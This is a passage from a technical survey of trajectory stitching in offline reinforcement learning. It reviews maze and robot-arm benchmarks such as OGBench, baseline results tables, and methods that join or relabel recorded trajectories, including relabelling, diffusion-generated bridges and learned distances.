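Another weakness they found is that the direction of travel in the original data depends largely on where the agent is. Along the top row of the umaze, for instance, the agent always moves right. A network can learn "in the top row, go right" and do well without using the goal.

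Ghugare and colleagues describe the overlap in words and with a drawing of the start and goal regions but give no percentage, so we can't tell what share of any particular score involved stitching. Their finding does mean that we can't infer an ability to stitch from a high maze score, and this applies equally to TD methods.

This criticism does not cover the mixed kitchen data. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared existing benchmarks in *OGBench* and listed D4RL's kitchen as testing stitching, but not its AntMaze. The D4RL data remains easy to obtain. *Minari* (2026) describes a public library of 338 datasets, 31 of them from D4RL. Readers of a new result on these mazes still need to check which pairs the training data contained.

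### Mazes split into regions

Ghugare and colleagues built replacement datasets in which no training trajectory contains both the start and the goal of a test pair. They used the same three layouts, once with a ball and once with an ant, for six tasks in total. They divided each maze into slightly overlapping regions, and in each region a different policy collected data by travelling between random points. At test time, the model had to start in one region and reach a goal in another. The overlaps provide shared points where trajectories from different regions can be joined.

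The random starts and goals also deal with the direction problem, because an agent in the top row of the new umaze data sometimes moves right and sometimes left, depending on its goal.

The researchers trained RvS and Decision Transformer on these datasets, with five random seeds each. They gave Decision Transformer a goal in place of its usual target return, and a history of five steps. Each task had between two and six test pairs. Both models struggled, as the theory predicts. RvS did better on five of the six tasks once its training examples included goals from other trajectories, which indicates that the tasks were solvable from the data.

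To test whether more data would help, Ghugare and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on ten million steps from each ball maze, ten times as many as before. Its success on unseen pairs hardly improved, as we would expect from the five-state example.

Adding layers to the network had no effect. This is weaker evidence because the original model had only three layers and represented each input with 128 numbers, so even a much deeper version would be small compared with a modern language model. It still suggests that a shortage of layers was not the main problem at this scale.

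### Where the remaining successes come from

The two models had low but nonzero success rates. Ghugare and colleagues attribute these successes to "spurious relations", patterns that hold in the training data and happen to lead to the right action in the test.

The three Decision Transformers that succeeded on the five-state problem had relied on such a pattern, a rule that ignored the goal. In the data for a companion experiment on a seven-state problem, the current state always determined the correct action, so the only rule of this kind available was a helpful one. All ten models made the unseen trip. Ghugare and colleagues then changed the data so that the correct action in the starting state depended on the goal, and all ten failed. They also checked the successful models and found that changing the goal did not change the output at the start.

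A similar problem is well known in image recognition. A network that learns to tell water birds from land birds may rely on the background, because most photographs of water birds show water. It then misclassifies a duck standing on a lawn. The remedy there is to ignore the background, but in stitching the model can't safely ignore any input, because the right action depends on both the state and the goal.

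This explanation is convincing for the small problems, because the success disappeared when the researchers removed the pattern. Extending it to the mazes is reasonable, but they did not run the same check on the maze models, which could also have learned something more useful, such as that nearby goals usually call for similar actions.

### How OGBench tests stitching

Ghugare and colleagues built their datasets to answer one question, whereas Park and colleagues designed OGBench as a general benchmark for reaching goals from offline data, with stitching as one of several abilities to test. It has eight types of environment and 85 datasets. The agent in its mazes can be a ball, an ant or a humanoid robot with 21 joints. The medium and large mazes have the same layouts as in D4RL, and a new giant maze is twice the size of the large one.

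Most combinations of maze and robot come with at least two datasets, and the ant has three:

- **Navigate:** a noisy expert travels through the maze to one random goal after another.
- **Stitch:** the expert makes only short trips, each at most four maze cells long. An agent may have to join as many as eight of them to reach a test goal.
- **Explore:** the robot sets off in a random direction and changes it every ten steps, with a lot of noise added. The trajectories cover the maze well, but few of them go anywhere useful.

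Comparing navigate with stitch is especially informative because the two datasets are the same size. For the ant in the large maze, navigate has 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps and stitch has 5,000 trajectories of 200 steps, so each totals a million steps. The ant's longest trips take roughly 1,000 steps, so an agent that completes them has to cover at least five times the length of any stitch trajectory.

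Every OGBench task has five test goals. Park and colleagues introduced this rule because D4RL uses only one, and results from a single goal can be misleading. On D4RL's version of the large ant maze, they found that a method called QRL scored 37 or 38, depending on the dataset, while another method scored 55 to 64. With five goals in the same maze, QRL scored 75 and the other method scored 34.

Park and colleagues also tuned their baselines carefully. Their version of goal-conditioned cloning scored 41 on one of D4RL's large ant datasets, where an earlier paper had reported 20. A gap this large makes it risky to compare scores from different papers.

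### The baseline methods

Five of their six baselines are enough to follow the maze results.

**GCBC** is goal-conditioned cloning as described earlier.

**GCIVL** learns a value V(s, g) for every state and goal by TD learning. The reward is −1 for each step until the agent reaches the goal. An error counts nine times as much when a recorded move turns out better than estimated as when it turns out worse, which pushes the value towards that of the best recorded moves. The policy then copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to higher-value states.

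**QRL** learns a distance d(s, g), the number of steps from s to g. Its network can only represent distances that obey the triangle inequality,

$$d(s,g)\le d(s,w)+d(w,g)$$

so the harbour can never be further from the hospital than the two halves of the trip by way of the square. Training pushes randomly chosen pairs of states as far apart as possible while keeping each recorded step at a length of about 1. The effect is like pulling on two knots in a net of string: they move apart until the shortest path between them is taut. That path can run through any number of trajectories.

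CRL trains a network to distinguish states that came later in the same trajectory from states picked at random. This gives a Monte Carlo estimate of how likely the logged behaviour was to reach each goal, but CRL has no mechanism for joining trajectories.

**HIQL** learns a value function much as GCIVL does, but it has an upper policy that chooses a subgoal and a lower policy that chooses actions to reach it.

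None of these baselines is a transformer or a diffusion model. GCBC's network for non-visual tasks has three layers of 512 units and takes only the current state and the goal as input. Its results therefore test the cloning objective that Decision Transformer also uses, but not Decision Transformer itself.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the five goals. "Images" means the agent receives a picture of the maze instead of a list of positions and joint angles.

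| Task | Data | GCBC | GCIVL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | navigate | 29 | 72 | 88 | 95 | 96 |
| Ant, medium maze | stitch | 45 | 44 | 59 | 53 | 94 |
| Ant, large maze | navigate | 24 | 16 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, large maze | stitch | 3 | 18 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Ant, giant maze | navigate | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
| Ant, giant maze | stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
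| Ball, large maze | stitch | 7 | 12 | 84 | 0 | 13 |
| Ball, giant maze | stitch | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | stitch | 29 | 12 | 18 | 36 | 88 |
| Ant, medium maze, images | navigate | 11 | 22 | 0 | 94 | 93 |
| Ant, medium maze, images | stitch | 67 | 6 | 0 | 69 | 87 |
| Ant soccer, open arena | navigate | 5 | 47 | 8 | 23 | 58 |
| Ant soccer, open arena | stitch | 24 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 15 |

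### What happens when the trajectories get shorter

In the large ant maze, the results look roughly as the theory predicts. When Park and colleagues replaced long trajectories with short ones, CRL fell from 83 to 11 and behavioural cloning from 24 to 3, while HIQL fell only from 91 to 67. They conclude that methods which estimate the best achievable value are better at stitching than CRL, which estimates the value of what the logged agents did.

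That conclusion depends heavily on HIQL. GCIVL also estimates the best achievable value, but it scored only 18 on the same stitch data. It reached one of the five goals 69% of the time, a second 23% of the time and the other three never. The QRL and CRL scores also depended on the first of these goals, which they reached 73% and 43% of the time. That goal was probably the easiest of the five, since cloning on the navigate data reached it 65% of the time and no other goal more than 18% of the time.

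GCIVL and HIQL learn their values in nearly the same way, so the gap between 18 and 67 must come largely from how they turn values into actions. Passing values from one log to the other was enough for stitching in the five-state example, but it is evidently not enough in a large maze with a neural network in place of a table.

The giant maze is harder still. With HIQL, the ant reached its goals 65% of the time after training on navigate data and 2% after training on stitch data. Both datasets again contain a million steps, but each navigate trajectory is now ten times as long as a stitch trajectory. No other baseline trained on stitch data got the ant to any goal more than 2% of the time. Diffusion planners from 2025 and 2026 scored far higher on giant stitch tasks, so these baselines' low scores don't show a limit on what the data allows.

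With the explore data, HIQL scored highest in the medium ant maze, at 37, and GCIVL scored highest in the large maze, at 10. Cloning scored 2 and 0. It suffers here both from the missing pairs and because most recorded actions were random, so copying them is a poor way to reach a goal.

The ball mazes do not fit the pattern. The ball's state has only two coordinates and the ant's has 29, so the ball's trajectories should pass much closer to each other and be easier to join. QRL's scores of 84 in the large maze and 50 in the giant one fit this expectation, but CRL scored 0 in the large maze, and HIQL dropped from 67 with the ant to 13 with the ball. Park and colleagues list the difficulty of this apparently simple task as an open question. These results show at least that a method can score low on a stitch dataset for reasons other than an inability to stitch.

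### When plain cloning does well

In the medium ant maze with image observations, cloning reached 67% and GCIVL, a TD method, reached 6%. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the simple account that TD learning can stitch and cloning cannot, since GCIVL should then have scored higher.

GCIVL's score of 6 mostly reflects its trouble with images. On the navigate version, where stitching matters much less, it scored only 22 from images but 72 when it received the ant's state directly. Park and colleagues point out that several of their methods struggle to extract what they need from images. HIQL, which learns values by the same kind of method, scored 87 on the image version of the stitch task.

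Cloning's score of 67 still needs explaining, and the results for individual goals suggest an explanation. Cloning reached four of the goals 80, 90, 69 and 97% of the time, but the fifth only 1% of the time. Without images, it reached the same four 70, 65, 21 and 70% of the time, and the fifth again 1%. An agent with a general ability to join trajectories would be unlikely to fail so completely on one goal while doing so well on the others. A rule of thumb that happens to suit most of the goals would produce this kind of split, which fits the account of spurious relations. However, Park and colleagues did not test for such rules, and the fifth goal was also among the harder ones for several other methods.

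Cloning also often did better on stitch data than on navigate data. Its score rose from 29 to 45 with the ant in the medium maze, from 8 to 29 with the humanoid and from 11 to 67 with images. A likely reason is that stitch data gives cloning more accurate labels. In a navigate trajectory, the ant visits one random goal after another. When GCBC picks a later state as the goal, the ant may have gone somewhere else first, so the recorded action may point in the wrong direction. In a short stitch trajectory, the ant is usually heading fairly directly for the later state. Cloning therefore gets cleaner examples of how to approach a goal, which can be enough in a small maze if the network extends the pattern slightly beyond the trajectories.

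On this reading, the network generalises beyond its training pairs, but only over a modest distance. In the large maze, cloning's score fell to 3 with the ant's state as input and 24 with images. In the giant maze, it was 0 with either input.

Cloning also appeared to win at ant soccer, in which the ant has to dribble a ball to a target. The stitch data contains trajectories of the ant walking without the ball and others of it dribbling with the ball close by, but none that combine the two. In the open arena, cloning succeeded 24% of the time, GCIVL 21% and HIQL 15%. Cloning's scores had a standard deviation of 8 points across training runs, so its lead over GCIVL is well within the noise. The lead also comes from a single goal, which cloning reached 73% of the time. Over the other four goals, cloning averaged about 12%, GCIVL about 18% and HIQL about 13%.

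Chance can also hide differences between methods. OGBench includes a maze with teleporters that send the ant to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. On the stitch data for this maze, cloning scored 31, GCIVL 39 and HIQL 36. On the large maze, which is the same size, they scored 3, 18 and 67. A lucky jump can presumably save the ant some of the joins it would otherwise need. Methods that learn only state values, such as HIQL, also tend to treat a lucky jump as a good decision, the error Paster and colleagues described in their gambling example.

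### Combinations of cubes and buttons

A maze has few enough places for a dataset to cover them all. But two of OGBench's robot-arm tasks have so many possible arrangements that the agent must also handle ones it has never seen.

In the Cube task, the arm rearranges one to four blocks. The data comes from a program that repeatedly moves a random block, sometimes placing it on top of another. The test requires particular arrangements, which can involve stacking or swapping blocks. GCIQL, the sixth baseline, did best in most versions. It resembles GCIVL but learns the values of actions as well as states.

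| Task | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 6 | 53 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| Two cubes | 1 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Three cubes | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puzzle, 3 × 3 buttons | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 4 buttons | 0 | 13 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 6 buttons | 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

One of the two-cube goals is a standard test of combination, in which the arm has to move both cubes. GCIQL succeeded in 55% of attempts, GCIVL in 51% and cloning in none. This agrees with the theory, but cloning also succeeded in only 6% of attempts with a single cube, where there is little to combine. It could therefore have failed with two cubes because it has trouble moving even one.

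Small changes in the data can matter as much as the choice of method, so a low score may not be due to the algorithm. Park and colleagues varied the amount of random noise in the recorded arm movements in a variant of the one-cube dataset. Success was 99% with the right amount of noise and 6% with none. Without noise, the data contains no examples of recovering from mistakes, so a learned policy that drifts slightly off course soon reaches states the data doesn't cover.

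The Puzzle task is a physical version of the game Lights Out. The arm presses buttons on a grid, and each press changes the colour of that button and its immediate neighbours. The data comes from random presses, and the goal is a particular pattern of colours. A 3 × 3 grid has only 2⁹ = 512 patterns, so a million steps of random play can show nearly all of them. A 4 × 6 grid has 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, and its dataset has five million steps. Even if every step showed a new pattern, the dataset would miss more than two thirds of them, and each press actually takes many steps.

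The drop in GCIQL's score from 95 to 12 is consistent with this difference in coverage, although the larger puzzle also needs up to 24 presses, compared with up to 9 for the smaller one. To solve the larger puzzle reliably, an agent would have to learn that each button works the same way whatever the rest of the board looks like. Joining recorded trajectories is not enough for this, because most of the states along the way appear in none of them.

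HIQL, the strongest method in the ant mazes, scored 12 on the smallest puzzle when it received the state directly and 73 when it received images. Park and colleagues suspect that the state-based version represents subgoals poorly. Good results in a maze do not necessarily carry over to other kinds of combination.

On the robot-arm tasks, Park and colleagues trained the value functions partly on random goals from anywhere in the dataset, so the training included starts and goals from different trajectories. They trained the policies only on goals from later in the same trajectory, because random goals usually made results worse. GCIQL's policy was therefore never trained on a start and goal from different trajectories, yet it solved the small puzzle 95% of the time. Park and colleagues find this approach unsatisfying because the policy then relies on the seemingly "magical" generalisation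 of neural networks to combine trajectories. They leave open how to train a policy on random goals without losing performance.

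## Training on trajectories joined together beforehand

The obvious way to cover the pairs missing from the logs is to make examples of them and add these to the training set. With enough correct examples of driving from the harbour to the hospital, the trip becomes an ordinary supervised learning problem. Correct examples are hard to get, however, because nobody has driven the route and the program cannot try it.

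Researchers make joined training examples by giving recorded actions new goals from other trajectories, simulating whole new trajectories, or generating a short segment that connects two recorded trajectories.

### Borrowing a goal from another trajectory

Ghugare and colleagues change only the goals. Before training, a clustering algorithm called k-means sorts all the states in the dataset into groups of nearby states. The program then draws a training example in the usual way, with a state s, an action a and a later state g from the same trajectory as the goal. Half the time, it goes on to replace the goal:

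1. Look up the group that g belongs to.
2. Pick a random state w from that group. This waypoint can come from any trajectory.
3. Pick a random state that comes after w in its own trajectory, and make it the new goal.

Suppose the original example is "at the harbour, heading for the square, turn left". The mill log also passes through the square and later reaches the hospital, so the new example can be "at the harbour, heading for the hospital, turn left". The change takes about five lines of code and doesn't use TD learning.

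The new example makes sense only if a van that can reach g can also reach w. Ghugare and colleagues therefore assume that, for every driver h,

$$\big|p_+^{\beta_h}(g\mid s,a)-p_+^{\beta_h}(w\mid s,a)\big|\le L\,\lVert g-w\rVert$$

This assumes that two nearby places are about equally likely to appear later in a trip that starts with the same action. The constant L limits how quickly this likelihood can change with distance. Under this assumption, they proved that the new goals approximately follow the distribution that would result from changing drivers once during a trip. The error is on the order of εL, where ε is the largest distance between two states in the same group.

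A single relabelling joins only two recorded pieces. Some OGBench tasks may require a trajectory made of eight, although a network might generalise from the shorter combinations. The proof also assumes that each group contains at most two states. The ball-maze experiments used between 20 and 80 groups for about a million states, so a typical group held more than ten thousand.

The method still improved RvS on five of the six mazes split into regions. Performance improved further when Ghugare and colleagues grouped the states by position alone, ignoring velocities and joint angles. This gain shows that the results depend heavily on the distance measure, and choosing a good one required knowing which numbers in the state mattered.

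Images have no such numbers, so the researchers compared them pixel by pixel. Relabelling still improved RvS on all four image tasks and Decision Transformer on three. The maze pictures show the ball from above, which probably makes them easier to compare than views from a camera on a moving robot. Ghugare and colleagues list the need for a distance measure as the method's main limitation.

A relabelled action can also be a poor choice even when the join is sound. If the second log doubles back towards the harbour, a new example may teach the van to drive via the square to reach a place next door to where it started. The method guarantees at best that some route to the goal begins with this action, and that route may be long.

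### Simulating whole trajectories

Zhou and colleagues generate complete new trajectories. Their method, MBRCSL (model-based return-conditioned supervised learning), first trains two networks on the logs. The behaviour policy copies the recorded action in each state without using a target return, and the dynamics model predicts the next state and reward after each action. The method then simulates trajectories from recorded starting states by alternating between the two networks, and keeps only those whose predicted return is higher than any in the dataset. Once it has enough of these, it trains a return-conditioned policy on them alone.

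The behaviour policy joins the trajectories. It is cloned from the pooled logs without conditioning on a goal, so it mixes routes from different logs. Selection by return then discards the less useful combinations.

Zhou and colleagues tested this in a maze where a ball must travel from a start S to a goal G. Half the recorded trajectories take a long detour to G. The other half go from S to a point M and never reach G, although the best route to G runs through M. The closer the ball is to G, the higher the reward at each step. The average return in the data was 40.7 and the highest was 71.8.

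MBRCSL averaged 91.5, well above the best recorded trajectory. Decision Transformer averaged 57.2, and plain cloning of the best tenth of the data averaged 54.0. MOPO, a TD method that also uses simulated experience, came closest with an average of 77.9, but its standard deviation over four training runs was 41.9.

In the version of this maze where the data did include the best route, return conditioning had averaged between 90 and 113. Building the route from pieces therefore lowered the return only slightly compared with having it in the data, although the best recorded trajectory in that version earned 137.9.

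Most of the improvement came from the new data. When Zhou and colleagues trained other policies on the same selected simulations, Decision Transformer rose to 79.8 and plain cloning reached 83.0. CQL reached only 49.0, even though the training set now contained good complete trajectories.

### Why plain cloning can recombine

Zhou and colleagues also tried three simulated robot-arm tasks, each with two phases. In PickPlace, the arm picks up an object and then puts it in a tray. In ClosedDrawer, it opens a drawer and takes out an object. In BlockedDrawer, it must close another drawer that is in the way before doing the same. Some recordings show attempts at the first phase only, while others begin with it complete and show attempts at the second. The return is 1 for completing the second phase and 0 otherwise.

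The table gives success rates in per cent. The "both phases" column is the product of the approximate success rates of the two kinds of recording. It roughly estimates how often an agent would succeed if it performed each phase as reliably as it was performed in the data.

| Task | Both phases | Plain cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL | MBRCSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace | 36 | 7 | 0 | 22 | 48 |
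| ClosedDrawer | 42 | 38 | 0 | 11 | 51 |
| BlockedDrawer | 54 | 61 | 0 | 34 | 68 |

Decision Transformer never succeeded, whereas plain cloning, which has no goal or target return, already reached 61% on BlockedDrawer. The target return is a likely reason. Zhou and colleagues conditioned Decision Transformer on a return of 1, but every trajectory with that return in the data starts after the first phase is complete, so the model had no example of the first phase with that target. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' harbour example has the same problem.

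Plain cloning has no target return to conflict with the data. It copies the first phase, after which the scene looks like the start of the second kind of recording, so it copies the second phase. Zhou and colleagues' version also took only the current state as input, so an unfamiliar history could not affect its actions, whereas Decision Transformer's input included a history of 20 steps. The two also used different kinds of network, so the target return may not account for the whole gap.

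This kind of recombination works when the recordings mostly show the same next step. After the first phase of a robot task, for example, they usually continue to the second. At the square in the delivery town, the recordings go in different directions, and a cloned policy has no way to prefer the hospital. MBRCSL adds that preference by keeping only good simulations, and it beat the rough guide on all three tasks.

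However, the method is sensitive to the quality of its networks. On PickPlace, Zhou and colleagues replaced the transformer that predicted the dynamics with a group of simpler networks, and the success rate fell from 48% to 0%. It also fell to 0% when they replaced the behaviour policy, a diffusion model, with networks that could represent only one typical action in each state. For example, if recorded drivers turn both left and right at a junction, such a network cannot represent both choices and may output an action between them that no driver took.

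Selecting simulations by predicted return can make model error worse. It favours simulations that score highly, which may be because they found a better route or because the model wrongly predicted that the ball would pass through an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues found that success on PickPlace rose with the number of selected simulations up to about 3,000, possibly because a few inaccurate simulations more easily spoil a small set. They leave random environments as an open problem.

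### Generating only the connection

MBRCSL relies on chance to join trajectories. If a trip needs seven joins and the cloned policy makes the correct turn half the time at each, an average of one simulation in 128 will complete it. Other methods pick two recorded trajectories and generate only the segment that connects them.

*DiffStitch* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) connects the last state of a random low-reward trajectory to the first state of a random high-reward one. The number of steps needed is unknown, so a diffusion model first predicts the states that would follow the low-reward trajectory. The method finds the predicted state most similar to the start of the high-reward trajectory and counts the steps up to that point. The diffusion model then fills in that number of states between the two trajectories. Separate networks infer the action between each pair of neighbouring states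 and the reward for each step.

To check the result, a dynamics model predicts the next state from every state and action in the new segment. Let ŝ be the predicted state and s the generated one. The program discards the whole segment if, at any step,

$$\lVert \hat{s}-s\rVert^2\ge\delta$$

where δ is a threshold between 1 and 16, chosen for each dataset. Li and colleagues removed this check in one of D4RL's simulated-walking environments, and performance fell in every case. But the check relies on a model trained on the same recordings, so it is likely to be least reliable where data is scarce, and new connections often pass through exactly such places.

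On nine simulated-walking datasets from D4RL, the added trajectories raised Decision Transformer's average score from 73.1 to 76.1. The average for Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a TD method that avoids evaluating unrecorded actions, rose from 79.5 to 83.8. Gains were larger when data was scarce, and with only a fifth of one dataset, Decision Transformer improved from 49.3 to 75.1. The extra data was therefore useful, but these tasks do not separate training pairs from test pairs, so the scores don't measure how much stitching the policies learned.

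Another result raises doubts about the generated data. On one dataset, Li and colleagues trained three methods on the augmented trajectories alone, and all three scored about 0, compared with more than 90 after training on the original data. They attribute this to noise, but it is still surprising because, by their description, each augmented trajectory includes the recorded steps on both sides of the join. Two of the three methods did best with four original examples for every augmented one.

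### Joins through walls

A program that joins trajectories at nearby states can easily connect two places on opposite sides of a wall. They may be a metre apart on the map but several minutes apart by road. A false join teaches the policy to drive into the wall, and the error can spread to every longer trajectory built from it.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRO*, found such targets behind walls when they used straight-line distance in OGBench's large ant maze. Their alternative is to measure distance in time steps. A network φ turns each state into a list of numbers, and training adjusts it so that

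$$\lVert\varphi(s)-\varphi(g)\rVert\approx\text{the fewest steps from } s \text{ to } g$$

On this measure, two places on either side of a wall should be far apart.

The network learns these distances by TD learning, much as GCIVL learns its values. To estimate the distance between two states that never share a trajectory, it has to combine information from several logs. A cloned policy trained on the resulting joins may use only supervised learning, but TD learning has already done part of the stitching. Ghugare and colleagues' relabelling does not use TD learning.

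To join trajectories, ASTRO looks for a state about M steps from the end of a recorded piece, where M is the length of the gap to fill. It then takes random pairs of states from the proposed sequence, compares each pair's learned distance with the number of steps between them, and rejects the sequence if the average mismatch is too large.

ASTRO generates the actions for the gap first and works out the states afterwards. In each round of noise removal, a learned dynamics model simulates the current actions and measures how far the resulting states are from the intended ones. The next round takes this error as an input, so it can correct the actions. Some impossible moves still remain. In the large ant maze, the dynamics-violation rate was 5.3%, compared with 17.4% for a version that, like DiffStitch, generated states first and inferred the actions from them.

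Yu and colleagues compared ways of choosing targets on four OGBench tasks, using flow Q-learning (FQL), a TD method whose policy can represent several actions in the same state. The average success rate was 18.6% on the original data, 24.6% with random targets, 25.9% with targets chosen by straight-line distance, and 36.8% with ASTRO. The straight-line version also drew its candidates from imitated behaviour, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance measure. Still, the results show that a plausible way of choosing joins can lose most of the benefit.

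The gains varied a lot between tasks. With FQL, success rose from 29.2% to 57.3% in the large ant maze and from 22.4% to 49.3% in ant soccer, but only from 5.3% to 10.4% in the giant ant maze, where success with IQL stayed at 0. These scores are for single-goal versions of the OGBench tasks, so they are not comparable with the five-goal results.

### Chaining many joins

Crossing the giant maze requires more than one good connection between trajectories. *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* (Lee and Choi, 2025) builds long trajectories with SCoTS, a method that adds one short piece at a time. SCoTS uses the same kind of learned distance as ASTRO but no reward.

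The program starts with a random recorded piece and picks a random direction in the space of learned distances. It finds the ten recorded pieces whose starting states are closest to the end of the current trajectory. It then chooses the one that best combines progress in the chosen direction with distance from places already visited. Without the second criterion, the trajectories cover less of the maze. If that criterion has too much weight, trajectories with different directions cover mostly the same parts of the maze.

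Because the end of one piece does not exactly match the start of the next, a diffusion model generates a new version of the chosen piece that begins where the current trajectory ends and finishes where the recorded piece finished. Lee and Choi compared the joins with the true simulator and found that this step greatly reduced impossible movements. But SCoTS has no step that rejects a bad join. In the large ant maze, it made 5,000 trajectories with 40 joins each.

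The table gives OGBench success rates, in per cent, before and after adding these trajectories. The planner is a diffusion model that first generates widely spaced waypoints and then fills in the states between them.

| Task | Planner before | Planner after | HIQL before | HIQL after | CRL before | CRL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, stitch | 36 | 93 | 67 | 91 | 11 | 19 |
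| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 87 | 2 | 55 | 0 | 2 |
| Ball, large maze, stitch | 17 | 100 | 13 | 67 | 0 | 39 |
| Ball, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 100 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 18 |
| Ant, large maze, explore | 13 | 98 | 4 | 77 | 0 | 19 |

The giant maze results change how we should interpret HIQL's earlier score of 2, because the same algorithm scored 55 when trained on longer trajectories.

More data alone is unlikely to explain the gains. Lee and Choi also tried SynthER, which generates individual steps without connecting them into trajectories. Across eight tasks, it raised HIQL's average only from 36.4 to 38.3, while SCoTS raised it to 73.4. The planner's improvement is harder to attribute to joined data alone, because the longer trajectories also let Lee and Choi extend its planning horizon from 101 steps on the original stitch data to 501 or 1,001. They also used separately trained controllers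 to carry out the plans.

Better coverage from joined trajectories helps only if the learning method can use it. CRL still reached only 19 in the large ant maze, so the examples of new trips in the joined data were evidently not enough. GCIQL stayed at 7 in that maze and fell from 31 to 26 with the ball in the large maze.

SCoTS also assumes that travelling from A to B takes as long as travelling back, because the distance between φ(A) and φ(B) is the same in both directions. This assumption holds in a maze but not on a one-way street. Lee and Choi warn about irreversible actions, such as some in object handling, and about environments with isolated regions. ASTRO's distance is also symmetric.

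Chen, Hamed and colleagues (2026), in *Extendable Planning via Multiscale Diffusion*, repeatedly join trajectories for a similar purpose. A diffusion planner trained on short trajectories has trouble making longer plans, so they lengthen the training data in rounds. Their program generates a bridge from the end of a trajectory without first choosing a destination. It then samples trajectories that could follow and keeps those that pass within a set distance of the bridge. It picks one of these at random and regenerates the bridge to lead smoothly into the chosen trajectory.

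In the linear version, each round adds one original trajectory to the result of the last round. In the exponential version, each round joins the last round's results to each other. The maze recordings are 130 to 160 steps long, while test trips can take up to 1,000 steps. If we ignore the bridges and any skipped steps, a typical 145-step trajectory passes 1,000 steps after six linear rounds or three exponential ones. The exponential version also covered more start-goal pairs in the researchers' experiments, but it leaves gaps in the range of trajectory lengths.

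The acceptance test is a distance threshold, with no separate check that the actions work. If distance is measured in a straight line, a bridge can pass by coming close to a trajectory on the other side of a wall. The second bridge may repair a small mismatch, but the diffusion model outputs a bridge even when no short connection exists. In the exponential version, a bad join also becomes part of both halves of later trajectories.

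### Checking joins from camera images

Real robots often have no list of object positions to compare. Two camera images can look alike even when the robot has gripped a sweater in one and narrowly missed it in the other. *Needlework* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) addresses this problem with NEEDLE, a method that uses colour images, the robot's joint or hand positions, and a record of whether each attempt succeeded.

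NEEDLE looks for shortcuts within a successful attempt, for connections to a faster successful attempt, and for ways to get from a failed attempt to a successful one. It first judges whether a connection would be useful. For two successful attempts, the number of steps saved is

$$\Delta=\text{steps left in the original}-(\text{bridge length}+\text{steps left after the target})$$

The program keeps a bridge between successful attempts only when it saves steps. For example, if an attempt has 100 steps left, a ten-step bridge to a point with 60 steps left saves 30.

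A diffusion model then proposes several action sequences for getting from the source image to the target image. A second network, the verifier, takes both images and a proposed sequence, and estimates for each action whether the robot would have reached the target by that point. NEEDLE keeps the shortest sequence that the verifier accepts.

The verifier learns from pieces of recorded behaviour, including some from failed attempts. Each positive example pairs a real sequence of actions with the state it reached. Negative examples pair the same actions with a state from much later in the recording or from another recording. Ren and colleagues set the acceptance threshold on recordings kept out of training, giving priority to avoiding false acceptances.

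"Verified" therefore means that the join passed a learned model's check; no robot carried it out before training. The positive examples all come from within single recordings, whereas many proposed joins connect different recordings. A low error rate within recordings does not guarantee a low error rate between them.

NEEDLE uses its bridges in a way that limits the damage from small errors. The policy learns the new actions from recorded images, not generated ones, taken at or shortly before the start of the bridge. Each new example ends where the bridge ends, so the policy isn't taught to continue with the target recording's actions from a slightly wrong position. The original examples also stay in the training set.

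Ren and colleagues tested the policies on two real tasks with a two-armed robot, running 50 trials per policy and task. NEEDLE beat the best competing method by 24 percentage points at folding a sweater and by 18 at putting dishes in a rack. The standard error of each difference can be as large as 10 points with this many trials, so the size of each gain is uncertain, though NEEDLE led on both tasks. Two competing policies failed mainly by repeating an inefficient movement from the demonstrations over and over. Some of NEEDLE's advantage may therefore come from removing detours and learning to recover from mistakes, neither of which requires a new combination of start and goal.

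### The number of possible joins

A dataset with a million states has about a trillion ordered pairs of states, and almost none of them make a useful join. Ren and colleagues thought trying every pair would take too much computation, so NEEDLE compares image features to find a limited set of candidate targets and keeps at most one bridge from each source. Because two states can look similar without the robot being able to get from one to the other, the verifier has to check that it can. If the image comparison misses the right target, the verifier cannot recover it.

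The number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of joins. With ten candidates at each of 40 joins, SCoTS has up to 10⁴⁰ possible chains from a single starting piece, but it builds only 5,000 trajectories in total. It can still do well because the policy does not need to see every possible trip and the selection rule spreads the trajectories across the maze. DiffStitch uses reward to narrow the choice, which suits a single task but helps less when a user may later ask for any goal. Li and colleagues leave better ways of choosing pairs to future work.

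TD learning does not need to list these combinations, because every trajectory that reaches the square can use the same value for it.

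## Replacing observed returns with learned values

The value that TD learning finds for the square can also correct the return labels that a return-conditioned model learns from. MBRCSL gave such a model new trajectories to copy, but keeping the recorded trajectories and changing the return label on each step takes less computation.

A return-to-go reflects only the trip it came from, so a good turn gets a low return-to-go if the van took a slow road later. When the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, every step of a successful trajectory has a return-to-go of 1 and every step of a failed one has 0, even where the two pass through the same state. In *ACT*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) also note that computing a return-to-go requires the rest of the trajectory. When they cut the recordings into chunks, Decision Transformer's performance dropped severely.

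### Two trips that cross

In the earlier example, the van made two trips from the harbour to the hospital. On trip A, it took 10 minutes to reach the square and 20 more to reach the hospital. On trip B, it took 25 and then 5. Both trips have a return of −30, so the returns give a model no basis for preferring trip A's faster road from the harbour.

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, learn a value function V with CQL, use it to relabel the data, and then train an ordinary Decision Transformer on the new labels. Their method, QDT, starts at the end of each trajectory and works backwards:

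$$R_t \leftarrow r_t+\max\big(R_{t+1},\,V(s_{t+1})\big)$$

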